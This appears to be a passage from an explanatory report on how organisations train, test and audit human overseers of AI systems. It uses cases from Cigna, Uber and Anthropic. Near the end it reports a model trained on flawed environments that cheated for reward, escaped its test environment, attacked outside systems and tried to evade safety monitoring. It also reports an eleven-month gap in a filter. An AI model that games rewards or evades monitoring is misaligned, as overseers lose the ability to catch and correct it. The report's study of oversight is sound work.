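An alert, skilled reviewer can still approve without looking because her employer measures something other than careful review. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how this can happen without AI. Debby Day, a medical director at the large American health insurer Cigna, reviewed cases that nurses had recommended for denial or were unsure about.

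Day checked the files and found mistakes. In one, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient. In another, the nurse recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to a hip. But Cigna's monthly dashboard, which it shared with more than 70 doctors, allotted four minutes to each request for advance approval of treatment. Day's score was low. In October 2020, the company put her on a plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned her that she could lose her job.

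Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated the score, so the reporters worked out a formula that reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors. They multiplied the number of cases of each type a doctor handled by the minutes allotted to that type, then divided the total by the hours worked. Under such a formula, a doctor who spends 12 minutes on a four-minute case scores 33% for that time, even if she prevents a wrongful denial, while one who pastes in the nurse's wording and moves on after two minutes scores 200%. Day and another former medical director said colleagues called the quicker approach "click and close".

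Cigna disputes much of this account. It called Day a disgruntled former employee, said it didn't know the term "click and close", and denied that doctors' pay depended on denials or the time they took. It also argued that approving every claim would be quicker than denying claims. Another former medical director said denials were quicker, because nurses supplied ready-made wording for them. If that is right, hurried reviewers choose whatever answer the workflow has already prepared, which was a denial for Day's colleagues and would be a refund for the retailer's overseer.

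Lack of authority has a similar effect. Suppose the overseer can approve a refund with one click but needs her supervisor's agreement and a written reason to reject one. After a few arguments she will probably reject only the worst cases, and later she may stop looking for the others because she wouldn't act on them anyway. Kasneci and Kasneci describe review by people who lack time, evidence or authority as oversight in name only.

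### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

Cigna's system for denying some claims in bulk is an extreme example of this problem. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the process, called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial.

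Former employees described PxDx as a list that Cigna had built more than a decade earlier. It was not a general-purpose AI system, and it did not write persuasive text or choose its own next steps. The case is therefore of little use for judging how well people review language models, but quite useful for understanding how an organisation can reduce a required review to a signature.

Insurance rules in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to sign 50 at a time.

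One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for it, saying it was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of appeals would have been weak evidence that few denials were wrong.

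Cigna first called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a fuller reply that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that sped up payments to doctors. It said PxDx covered about 50 low-cost procedures and that its denials were less than 1% of all claims. It added that patients had already received their treatment and most would owe nothing extra after a denial.

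These points bear on how much harm PxDx did, and the last one matters if accurate. They don't answer the question about review, because the July statement leaves out how long the doctors spent on each denial and whether they opened the files. The courts haven't settled that question either. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California let part of a class action proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them. The parties were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

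### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green sees such failures as a reason to distrust rules that call for human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. When those algorithms fail, the policies let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line reviewers.

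Green goes further than Elish, who describes operators taking the blame for accidents. Green argues that the promise of a human reviewer can be the reason a system is adopted at all. An agency might hesitate to let software cut people's benefits, but feel comfortable once a caseworker has to click "confirm".

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. If the agency planned to have a caseworker check every decision, for example, it would need results showing that caseworkers catch the errors.

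### Can better design answer him?

Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight can fail easily, that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own, and that in some settings people may be unable to do the job at all. But they treat most of these failures as design problems that better tools and training, and more time and authority, can reduce.

They describe three levels of ambition. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy is the most demanding level, because the person and the AI together must do better than either would alone. The distinction weakens one common use of the Vaccaro results, which mostly show that synergy is hard to achieve. The retailer's overseer needs to catch enough of the expensive mistakes without blocking too many good refunds, and a team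 can design for that. She doesn't need to outperform the agent across all refunds.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest matching the level of review to the risk, adding an independent check on high-risk actions, and having reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. A doctor who had to write even one sentence about each patient couldn't sign 50 denials in ten seconds, although under a tight target she might soon start pasting the same sentence for every patient.

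Green has the better evidence on what happens by default. Decades of research on automation and Anthropic's recent experiment show that people who only receive a prompt miss a lot. His claim that oversight rules encourage agencies to adopt bad systems is harder to test because we can't observe what the same agencies would have done without the rules.

Defenders of oversight can cite experiments in which particular designs, such as asking people to decide first, reduced over-reliance. They also have some evidence from real work, since Taobao's workers kept quality up in some of the chats they took over. They mostly lack proof that well-designed oversight reduces harms in practice. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature contains arguments for most accountability mechanisms but no measurements of them, and often doesn't specify who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority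 to overrule.

Applying Green's test fairly also means checking whether the AI and its overseers together do less harm than the people they would replace. Caseworkers, doctors and refund clerks made mistakes before AI arrived, and few had to prove their accuracy before they started work. An agency that rejects every system with imperfect oversight may keep a worse process.

Neither side would accept an untested reviewer as a safeguard, but they disagree in practice about what an organisation may do while it gathers evidence. That should depend on whether it can undo the harm. The retailer can start its agent on a few hundred small refunds a week, measure what its overseers miss and correct the mistakes. An insurer that refuses advance approval for a cancer drug can't make up for lost months of treatment, so before it relies on its reviewers, it should have to show that they catch wrongful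 denials.

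## What training do overseers need, and does it work?

Overseers can learn to catch more of an AI system's errors, but telling them to be careful achieves little. In experiments, people who had practised with a tool that sometimes failed noticed far more of its later failures than people who had only heard a warning.

### What the job requires

The curriculum can follow the steps the overseer took in the jacket case. If her manager had wanted the late refunds to continue, she would also have had to argue with him.

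| Task | What she has to learn | How she can practise |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the agent's failures | It skips the order record, invents discounts and splits large refunds | Past cases with known errors |
| Know the domain | The returns policy, and customers' rights over faulty goods | Handling returns herself |
| Read the monitoring tools | What an alert means, and what the tools never flag | Logs with some alerts removed |
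| Intervene | When to hold one refund, pause them all or escalate | Simulated incidents |
| Record a decision | What she opened, what she found and why she decided as she did | A colleague reconstructs the decision from her notes |
| Disagree under pressure | How to keep a pause in place when a manager wants it lifted | A colleague plays the manager |

Gaube and colleagues add that overseers increasingly need technical knowledge of how models behave and go wrong. The retailer's staff need to know that the agent can write "I have checked your order" without having checked it, but they don't have to learn programming for this.

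A general AI literacy course covers much less. It can help a company meet the softened literacy duty in the EU's AI Act, and it teaches basics that all staff can use, but it doesn't teach the rules for a particular job, such as when a five-month-old jacket qualifies for a refund. It also may not improve how well staff judge AI output. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people acted as a language model in training and afterwards rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 in a control group of 133. Trust in AI fell in both groups. The literacy ratings don't show whether anyone got better at catching errors.

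Some courses do change behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that after a short workshop, middle-school students accepted fewer vague prompts and asked a language model more follow-up questions. But they weren't reliably better than other students at telling vague prompts from well-specified ones. According to *Why We Still Trust AI Too Much*, a Prompt Index blog summary of another study, a short lesson left students just as reliant on ChatGPT's wrong answers and made them reject more of its correct ones. This second-hand account deserves little weight, but the risk is real for the retailer, because overseers who only become more suspicious will block more honest customers' refunds.

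Research on physicians doesn't settle whether training works. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial with 60 doctors in Pakistan, but all of them had received AI training, so the trial can't show what the training contributed.

### Practising with a tool that fails

Better evidence comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), a laboratory experiment at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it also failed during training, staying silent on two of ten faults. These students recorded each fault they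 noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after every 20-minute unit.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the miss, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the warned group failed to notice, against 18% of the others, apparently because the warned group had learned from the first miss to check the aid. Overseers will probably learn from the first such failure they experience, so it is better for it to happen in training than when a customer's money is at stake.

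The benefit was narrow, however. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with little difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found the opposite pattern. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Practice with bad refunds that the monitor has flagged therefore probably won't teach the retailer's overseers to find the ones it missed, and they need practice with both.

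Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested whether the lesson from an early failure lasts. They gave 88 students a similar task in which the aid always made a wrong diagnosis at the end. Half the students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. Only 2 of these 44 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. Among students who worked for two hours, those who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the relevant readings throughout, even as their trust in the aid recovered, compared with 92% for the others.

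Two hours is still a short time, and both experiments measured the effect on the same day as the failure. The participants were students, and each group in the first experiment had only about a dozen. They could also use instruments to prove the aid wrong, whereas a refund decision may depend on whether a customer's story is plausible. The results are good evidence for including failures in training, but they don't show how an overseer will behave after a month without failures.

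### Warnings, second reviewers and accountability

Instructions would save companies time if they worked as well as practice. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested several instructions on 144 students who flew a simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. An automated monitor failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Telling students that they must verify the monitor's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message.

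Explaining automation bias and its two typical errors worked better. Students who heard this explanation and learned how to avoid the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed about as many unannounced events as everyone else. The explanation takes little effort to give and should be part of any overseer's first day, although students who received it still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

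Pairs did no better than individuals. The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which realistically imitated a busy colleague but made this a weak test of a dedicated second reviewer. The retailer still shouldn't assume that a second overseer at the same screen makes up for poor training.

The evidence that accountability makes people check automation more carefully is mixed. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. But in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when experimenters imposed accountability on pilots. Only a later analysis found a link with the accountability that pilots said they felt. Careful pilots may simply feel more responsible, so threatening overseers with blame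 is unlikely to produce the same behaviour. Regularly asking overseers to explain how they checked a case is reasonable to try, although these experiments don't establish that it works.

### From practice cases to live work

The retailer first needs a library of past cases with known answers. Each case should include only what an overseer could have seen at the time, and two experienced people should independently reach the same answer before the case is added. The library also needs correct decisions that look wrong, such as a refund on a five-month-old jacket with a faulty zip. To give overseers practice at finding errors that the monitor misses, trainers can copy the Berlin procedure, which includes ten faults in a session, gives no alert for two of them and provides feedback every 20 minutes.

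Next, the trainee handles simulated incidents on a test copy of the system. The agent starts refunding everyone, and she has to work out what is happening and decide whether to pause it. Halfway through, a colleague playing the head of online service phones to complain that the pause is costing thousands. In some sessions the stop button doesn't work, and she has to get the agent's credentials cancelled. Afterwards the trainer goes through the timeline with her, including what she believed at each point. The exercise gives her practice in disagreeing, but it won't help much if her performance score on the job falls whenever she stops to check.

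In shadow review, the trainee then judges the same live alerts as an experienced overseer. Neither sees the other's answer, and only the experienced overseer's decision affects the customer. They compare answers at the end of the day, and a third person settles disagreements, since the experienced overseer can be wrong too. At 40 alerts a day for two working weeks, the trainee would review 400. If 8% are real, as in the staffing example, she would see about 32 real problems. That is enough to learn what ordinary cases look like but too few to cover every kind of error, so she also needs the library.

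### A qualification test with a pass rule

Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute skills test. An overseer should have to pass something similar before working alone.

The test has to measure both how often trainees accept incorrect AI advice and how often they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) discusses a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A trainee who rejects everything catches every error without having this ability. A count of overrides is therefore no better a measure than an approval rate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

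Suppose the retailer's test has 120 cases that the trainee hasn't seen before. The agent decided 90 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and the monitor flagged only some of the errors. At the normal pace of six minutes a case, the test takes two days. To pass, she must:

- catch at least 26 of the 30 errors;
- reject no more than 9 of the 90 correct decisions;
- pause refunds within ten minutes in a simulated incident, and keep the pause in place when a manager objects without giving new evidence;
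- leave notes on ten cases from which an assessor can reconstruct what she checked and why she decided as she did.

The table shows how four trainees would do on the first two conditions. Its second row applies the rates from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* to this test:

| Trainee | Errors caught (of 30) | Correct decisions rejected (of 90) | Total overrides | Result on these cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
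| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| Performs like the experiment's participants | 12 | 25 | 37 | Fail |
| Discriminates well | 28 | 9 | 37 | Pass |
| Rejects everything | 30 | 90 | 120 | Fail |

The test needs this many errors because a weak trainee is more likely to pass a short one by luck. If each error is equally hard, someone who normally catches 70% of errors has about a 3% chance of catching 26 or more out of 30. With only ten errors and a pass mark of nine, the same person's chance of passing would be 15%. Someone who normally catches 95% would pass the 30-error test about 98% of the time. Retakes weaken the standard. A trainee who catches 80% has about a 26% chance of passing on one attempt but nearly 60% over three, so the retailer should require more practice before a retake and use new cases each time.

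When a trainee fails, the trainer needs to know why. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) scores people who answer first, then see the AI's advice and can change their answers. Suppose that in ten cases a trainee's first answer is right and the agent's is wrong, and she switches to the agent's answer in four of them. She knew the policy in those four but gave way, so she needs practice in resisting bad advice. If her first answers are mostly wrong, she needs to learn more about returns.

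The thresholds are examples, and the retailer should set its own according to the harm each kind of mistake causes. A pass would also show only what the trainee can do when she expects errors. A quarter of the test cases are wrong, far more than in most live work, so she may look less carefully on the job. To find out, the retailer would have to place known errors among her real cases.

### Training supervisors

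A shift supervisor has to judge other people's reviews, and being good at handling refunds doesn't teach her to do that. An overseer can approve a good refund without opening the order, or check everything carefully and still be wrong, so a supervisor who looks only at outcomes will sometimes praise guessing and criticise careful work.

Trainers could give her 20 finished reviews with known answers, including several of each kind, and have her mark the decision and the checking separately. A second supervisor should mark the same reviews. If the two supervisors often disagree, the retailer's standard is probably unclear, and retraining the overseers won't fix that.

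Supervisors also need to learn that logs can't show whether an overseer took in the information they opened. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Five of them had opened every reading needed to prove it wrong, but four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had seen. So when a log shows that an overseer opened the order record, the supervisor should sometimes ask what date was on it.

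The rest of her training covers her own decisions. In simulated incidents, she practises lifting, narrowing or extending a pause within the 30 minutes the retailer allows. She should also practise responding to overseers who object to her decisions, since they will soon stop objecting if she reacts badly.

### Refreshers after a model change

The Berlin results suggest that overseers need practice with each type of failure, and a new model can fail in new ways. Before the vendor switches models, the retailer's technical investigator could run the new one on a few hundred stored chats and compare its decisions with the old model's. The trainers would add the new errors to the library and remove those that no longer occur. Each overseer would then practice on 30 fresh cases with feedback before reviewing the new model's work alone.

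At six minutes each, 30 cases take an overseer three hours, or 90 hours for a team of 30. Thirty cases are too few to requalify anyone reliably, but they let overseers see the new failures before these reach customers. An overseer who misses several should practice more and retake the full test.

The plan depends on the vendor giving advance notice of model changes, so the retailer's contract should require it. If the vendor changes the model without warning, the retailer can lower the agent's refund limit until the overseers have trained on the new version.

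### When relying on the system is reasonable

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Another of Skitka's experiments suggests that people are hard to talk out of depending on automation because it improves their overall performance. Students with an automated monitor responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without one, even though they missed more of the six events that the monitor failed to announce (an average of 2.4, compared with 0.2).

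However, training can be useful even if it doesn't remove this reliance. In the experiments from Manzey's own laboratory, participants who encountered failures became less reliant, but only on the function that had failed. The retailer similarly wants an overseer to trust the agent to correct an address but check the purchase date on a refund.

The objection is stronger over longer periods. In the two-hour experiment, trust recovered from one failure after about 20 correct diagnoses. An overseer may see thousands of correct refunds between serious errors. A week's training in January is unlikely to keep her alert in June without further practice or known errors placed among her live cases.

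Some checks shouldn't depend on a person staying alert. If software can compare the order date with the 30-day limit, the retailer should have it hold late refunds automatically, and should train people for the judgements that software can't make.

### Where experienced reviewers will come from

Experience in the underlying work helps most when the AI is wrong, so its value is hard to see in cases where the AI is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. With correct suggestions, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 82.3%. With wrong suggestions, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

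The advantage isn't always that large. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors shown an incorrect AI label for a tutoring decision were wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. When the AI gave only a written rationale, the two groups didn't differ significantly. This is discouraging for companies whose overseers mostly read fluent explanations from a language model.

People used to gain this experience in junior jobs that AI is now taking over. Suppose the retailer employs 30 overseers, six leave each year, and a good replacement needs two years of handling returns. The retailer then needs at least 12 clerks learning the work at any time, or 24 if only half become overseers. If the agent handles every return, the retailer has no clerks learning the work.

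Watching an AI work is a poor substitute for training. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 novice medical students correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve them. The students were also not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so beginners may not realise when they need help.

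A case library could shorten the apprenticeship, because a clerk who may see only a few fraudulent returns a year at work can study fifty in a week. But the library contains only errors that somebody has already recognised, and the retailer also needs people who notice unfamiliar ones.

Gaube and colleagues call for deliberate investment in maintaining overseers' expertise. For the retailer, that could mean reserving some ordinary chats for junior staff, who would decide each case before seeing what the agent would have done. Experienced overseers could also handle returns themselves one day every two weeks. With 30 overseers, this takes the equivalent of three full-time staff, but it keeps all 30 able to take over if the retailer has to switch off the agent. Hiring people who learned the work elsewhere is cheaper, as long as other companies still employ returns clerks.

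## How can an organisation tell whether its oversight procedures are followed?

Uber's self-driving test cars had cameras that could show whether the safety driver was watching the road, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

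Uber's rules allowed it to dismiss drivers for using a phone at the wheel. The company told investigators that managers checked the recordings at random, but conceded that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It kept a record only when a check found a violation, so these figures don't show how many checks managers made.

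The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched recordings of the driver in the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, no colleague had reported her, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" among the contributing factors.

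In a practice check, an organisation has to find out whether the review happened, whether it was competent and whether it changed anything. Organisations can fail at any of these separately. Uber's supervisors mostly didn't review the recordings. Cigna's doctors signed their denials, reportedly after 1.2 seconds each. OpenAI's staff correctly diagnosed the alert of 27 June, but the test run continued.

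### Did the review happen?

The simplest method is to compare the reviews that the procedure required with those in the log. If the retailer's overseers must open the order record before they approve a flagged refund, software can check yesterday's refunds against the log of who opened which record and when. This will reveal alerts that nobody opened and refunds that an overseer approved before looking at the order.

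The list of required reviews should come from a system other than the monitor. If it comes from the alert queue, a refund that the monitor failed to flag will be missing from both lists, so comparing them won't reveal the omission. The retailer's payment system is a better source because every refund passes through it.

Logs can also show that a review was too short to be real, since nobody can read a chat and check an order in four seconds. The practice checker should look at individual times, because an average can hide very short reviews. An overseer who spends ten seconds on half her cases and 11 minutes 50 seconds on the rest averages six minutes, which is the normal pace. A long review time is only weak evidence of a careful review, because the clock keeps running when she leaves her desk.

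Software can't check whether an overseer's notes match the evidence, so the practice checker has to read some reviews. A random sample of 59 is a useful minimum. If 5% of reviews broke the procedure, the chance of finding no breaches in a sample of 59 would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. If the sample has no breaches, the checker can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 5%. To claim a rate below 1% with the same confidence, the checker would need a random sample of 299 reviews with no breaches.

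A single breach among the 59 raises the upper limit to about 8%. A sample of 93 with no more than one breach would support the original claim of under 5%, but only if the checker had chosen that size in advance. If he instead starts with 59 and adds 34 whenever he finds one breach, a team with a 5% breach rate will pass about 7.5% of the time.

The sample has to be random, unlike Uber's checks, which mostly followed a tip, but it can still miss one careless person. Suppose one of the retailer's 30 overseers does a thirtieth of the reviews and never opens the order record. A sample of 59 reviews has about a 14% chance of including none of hers. Reconciling all the logs would reveal the problem the next morning, so it makes sense to automate that check and use the sample for what software can't judge.

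### Was it competent?

Override rates are an easy first check, but they depend on how many of the cases were bad. They are more informative if software assigns alerts to overseers at random, so that everyone gets a similar mix. If the team overrides the agent on 8% of alerts, an overseer who reviews 400 should override about 32, and chance variation would usually put the number between 21 and 43. An overseer who overrides only 12 may be missing errors, while one who overrides 70 may be blocking honest customers. In a team of 30, one or two people will fall outside the range by chance, so the checker should read their cases before drawing conclusions.

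In a blind second review, another overseer judges the same case without seeing the first decision. This catches slips and shows where the rules are unclear. But the agreement rate can be high even when neither overseer is paying attention. Two overseers who each reject 3% of refund requests at random will agree on about 94% of cases, nearly always because both approved.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two overseers agreed on 96% of cases, kappa would be (0.96 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942), or about 0.3, which is poor.

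Second reviews are especially useful for dismissed alerts, because a wrongly dismissed alert usually gets no further attention. For example, Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed alerts about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. Many such flaws let a model earn rewards by cheating.

To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. The company suspects that flawed environments contributed to its real security incidents but doesn't consider them the only cause.

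Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It says only that reviewers wrongly dismissed flags in "some cases", so outsiders can't tell whether one dismissal in 100 was wrong or one in three. Blind second reviews of a random sample of dismissals would give an estimate of the error rate.

Two reviewers can still make the same mistake, particularly if they learned the same wrong rule. To measure how many errors overseers miss, the organisation needs cases where it already knows the correct answer.

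### Seeded cases

Airport security has used seeded cases, called threat image projection, for more than twenty years. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, or fails to, a message tells them the threat was artificial. The airport can measure how many threats each screener catches, and screeners get practice at finding objects they would otherwise rarely see.

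At the retailer, the practice checker could take an old error, such as the refund on the five-month-old jacket, change the details and put it in the live queue as a seeded case. The payment system would recognise the seeded order and hold the money. Overseers would know that some cases are seeded, but not which ones. If someone escalated a seeded case, the checker would step in before anyone called the vendor. Some errors should appear without an alert, among the ordinary chats that overseers sample, because the Berlin experiments suggest that finding a missed fault takes a different skill from correcting a flagged one.

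Results from seeded cases can overstate how well overseers catch real errors. The checker may choose obvious errors, or overseers may notice that all the fake orders start with the same digits. Seeding may also make overseers more alert, which is a good reason to keep doing it, but the results won't show how the team would perform without it.

Suppose an overseer catches 28 of 40 seeded errors. Her hit rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere in that range. To qualify for the job, she had to catch at least 26 of 30 errors, or 87%. The whole interval is below 87%, so if the seeded errors were no harder than those in the qualifying test, she is probably doing worse on the job than she did when she qualified.

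If each person receives one seeded error per working day, collecting 40 results for one person takes two months. A team of 30 would produce 600 results in a month, enough to estimate the team's hit rate to within about four percentage points. The retailer can therefore act on the team's figure every month, but it should wait longer before judging an individual.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The hit rate doesn't measure how many honest customers the overseer blocks, so the checker also looks at how she handled 200 cases that two experienced colleagues had independently judged sound. She flagged 12 of them, a false-alarm rate of 6%.

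Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, combines the two rates. It assumes that each case arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer, and that she flags a case when her suspicion passes a threshold. Bad refunds tend to arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but the two groups overlap.

Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well she can tell bad cases from sound ones. It is the difference between the average suspicion that bad cases arouse in her and the average that sound ones do, in standard deviations. At zero, she can't tell them apart. The criterion, written c, is the position of her threshold for flagging a case relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive value means she is reluctant to flag, and a negative value means she flags readily.

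To calculate them, the checker converts each rate to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve:

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.52 − (−1.55), or about 2.1.
- c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.52 − 1.55), or about 0.5.

The overseer can therefore distinguish bad refunds from sound ones fairly well, but she hesitates to flag the bad ones. With this many cases, the estimates are rough, and the 95% interval is about 1.6 to 2.6 for her sensitivity and about 0.3 to 0.8 for her criterion. The interval for her criterion is entirely above zero, so her reluctance is probably real.

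Comparing her with two imaginary colleagues shows why the retailer needs both numbers:

| Overseer | Errors caught (of 40) | Sound cases flagged (of 200) | Sensitivity | Criterion | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to flag | 28 | 12 | 2.1 | 0.5 | Find out what makes flagging costly |
| Poor at telling cases apart | 28 | 60 | 1.0 | 0 | More practice or better information |
| Equally skilled, neutral threshold | 34 | 30 | 2.1 | 0 | None, if the false alarms are affordable |

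The first two overseers have the same hit rate but different problems. A course in spotting bad refunds probably wouldn't help the reluctant one. She may be holding back because each rejection needs her supervisor's agreement, or because she has a target for cases per hour.

Her reluctance may also be sensible. Under the theory, she flags a case once the evidence is about 2.9 times as likely to come from a bad refund as from a sound one. (This ratio is e raised to the power of d′ × c.) The staffing example had about 11 false alerts for each real one. At those odds, her threshold is best if a missed error costs about 3.8 times as much as a false alarm (11.1 divided by 2.9). If a wrong refund costs €60 and holding a sound one costs €20 in staff time and goodwill, her threshold is about right. If the missed errors include wrong medical advice, she should flag far more often.

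These calculations assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real cases. They are accurate enough to help choose between retraining an overseer and changing her targets, but a difference of 0.1 between colleagues is not meaningful.

### Stop drills, observation and interviews

Seeded cases only test how staff judge individual refunds, so the retailer also has to test whether staff can stop the agent. In an unannounced drill, the practice checker sends in a batch of fake customers at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and the agent starts approving refunds far over the limit. He records how long the overseer takes to notice, how long she takes to pause refunds, and how many more the agent issues after she presses the button. The payment system holds the fake refunds, but the pause also stops real ones, so he picks a quiet hour and ends the pause after a few minutes.

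Drills are good for finding specific faults, such as a deputy whose login no longer works or a holding message that never appears, but an organisation can run too few of them to estimate reliability well. After five drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After twelve, it could still be as high as 22%. A drill is also no guide to reliability if somebody warns the shift beforehand.

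Checkers can observe and interview overseers to find causes that the numbers don't show. A checker who spends a morning beside an overseer may learn that the order record takes 40 seconds to load, so everyone approves small refunds without it. But people work more carefully when someone is watching, and in interviews they can be wrong about what they did.

The Uber investigation shows that interviews can reveal daily practice but can also be unreliable. Supervisors admitted that they rarely reviewed the recordings, which was better evidence of daily practice than the company's statement that managers did random spot checks. But the driver said that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and the recording showed her taking the phone out before the trip and placing it in the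 centre console.

At the retailer, the checker could ask an overseer to explain one of yesterday's decisions and then compare her account with the log. The checker could also ask what would make her hesitate to flag a refund, because no log records that.

### Are the monitoring tools running?

Even alert overseers can't review cases that never reach them. This happened on a large scale during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters. According to The Next Web's account of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, about 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered human-feedback platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Logging was also off, so an empty log was not evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

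Two commentaries on the Risk Report also describe the gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the newsletter writer thezvi points out how long such mistakes last. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, notes that because of the gap, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

Anthropic then had a Claude model search everything people had typed during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from elsewhere. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

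That result is only partly reassuring. About 378 transcripts came from red-teaming, and a clean sample of 30 can't rule out that around 9% of them, or 34 transcripts, were concerning. Anthropic also acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. That person's transcripts would have been in the group that staff mostly didn't read. At six minutes each, one person could have read all 378 in about a week.

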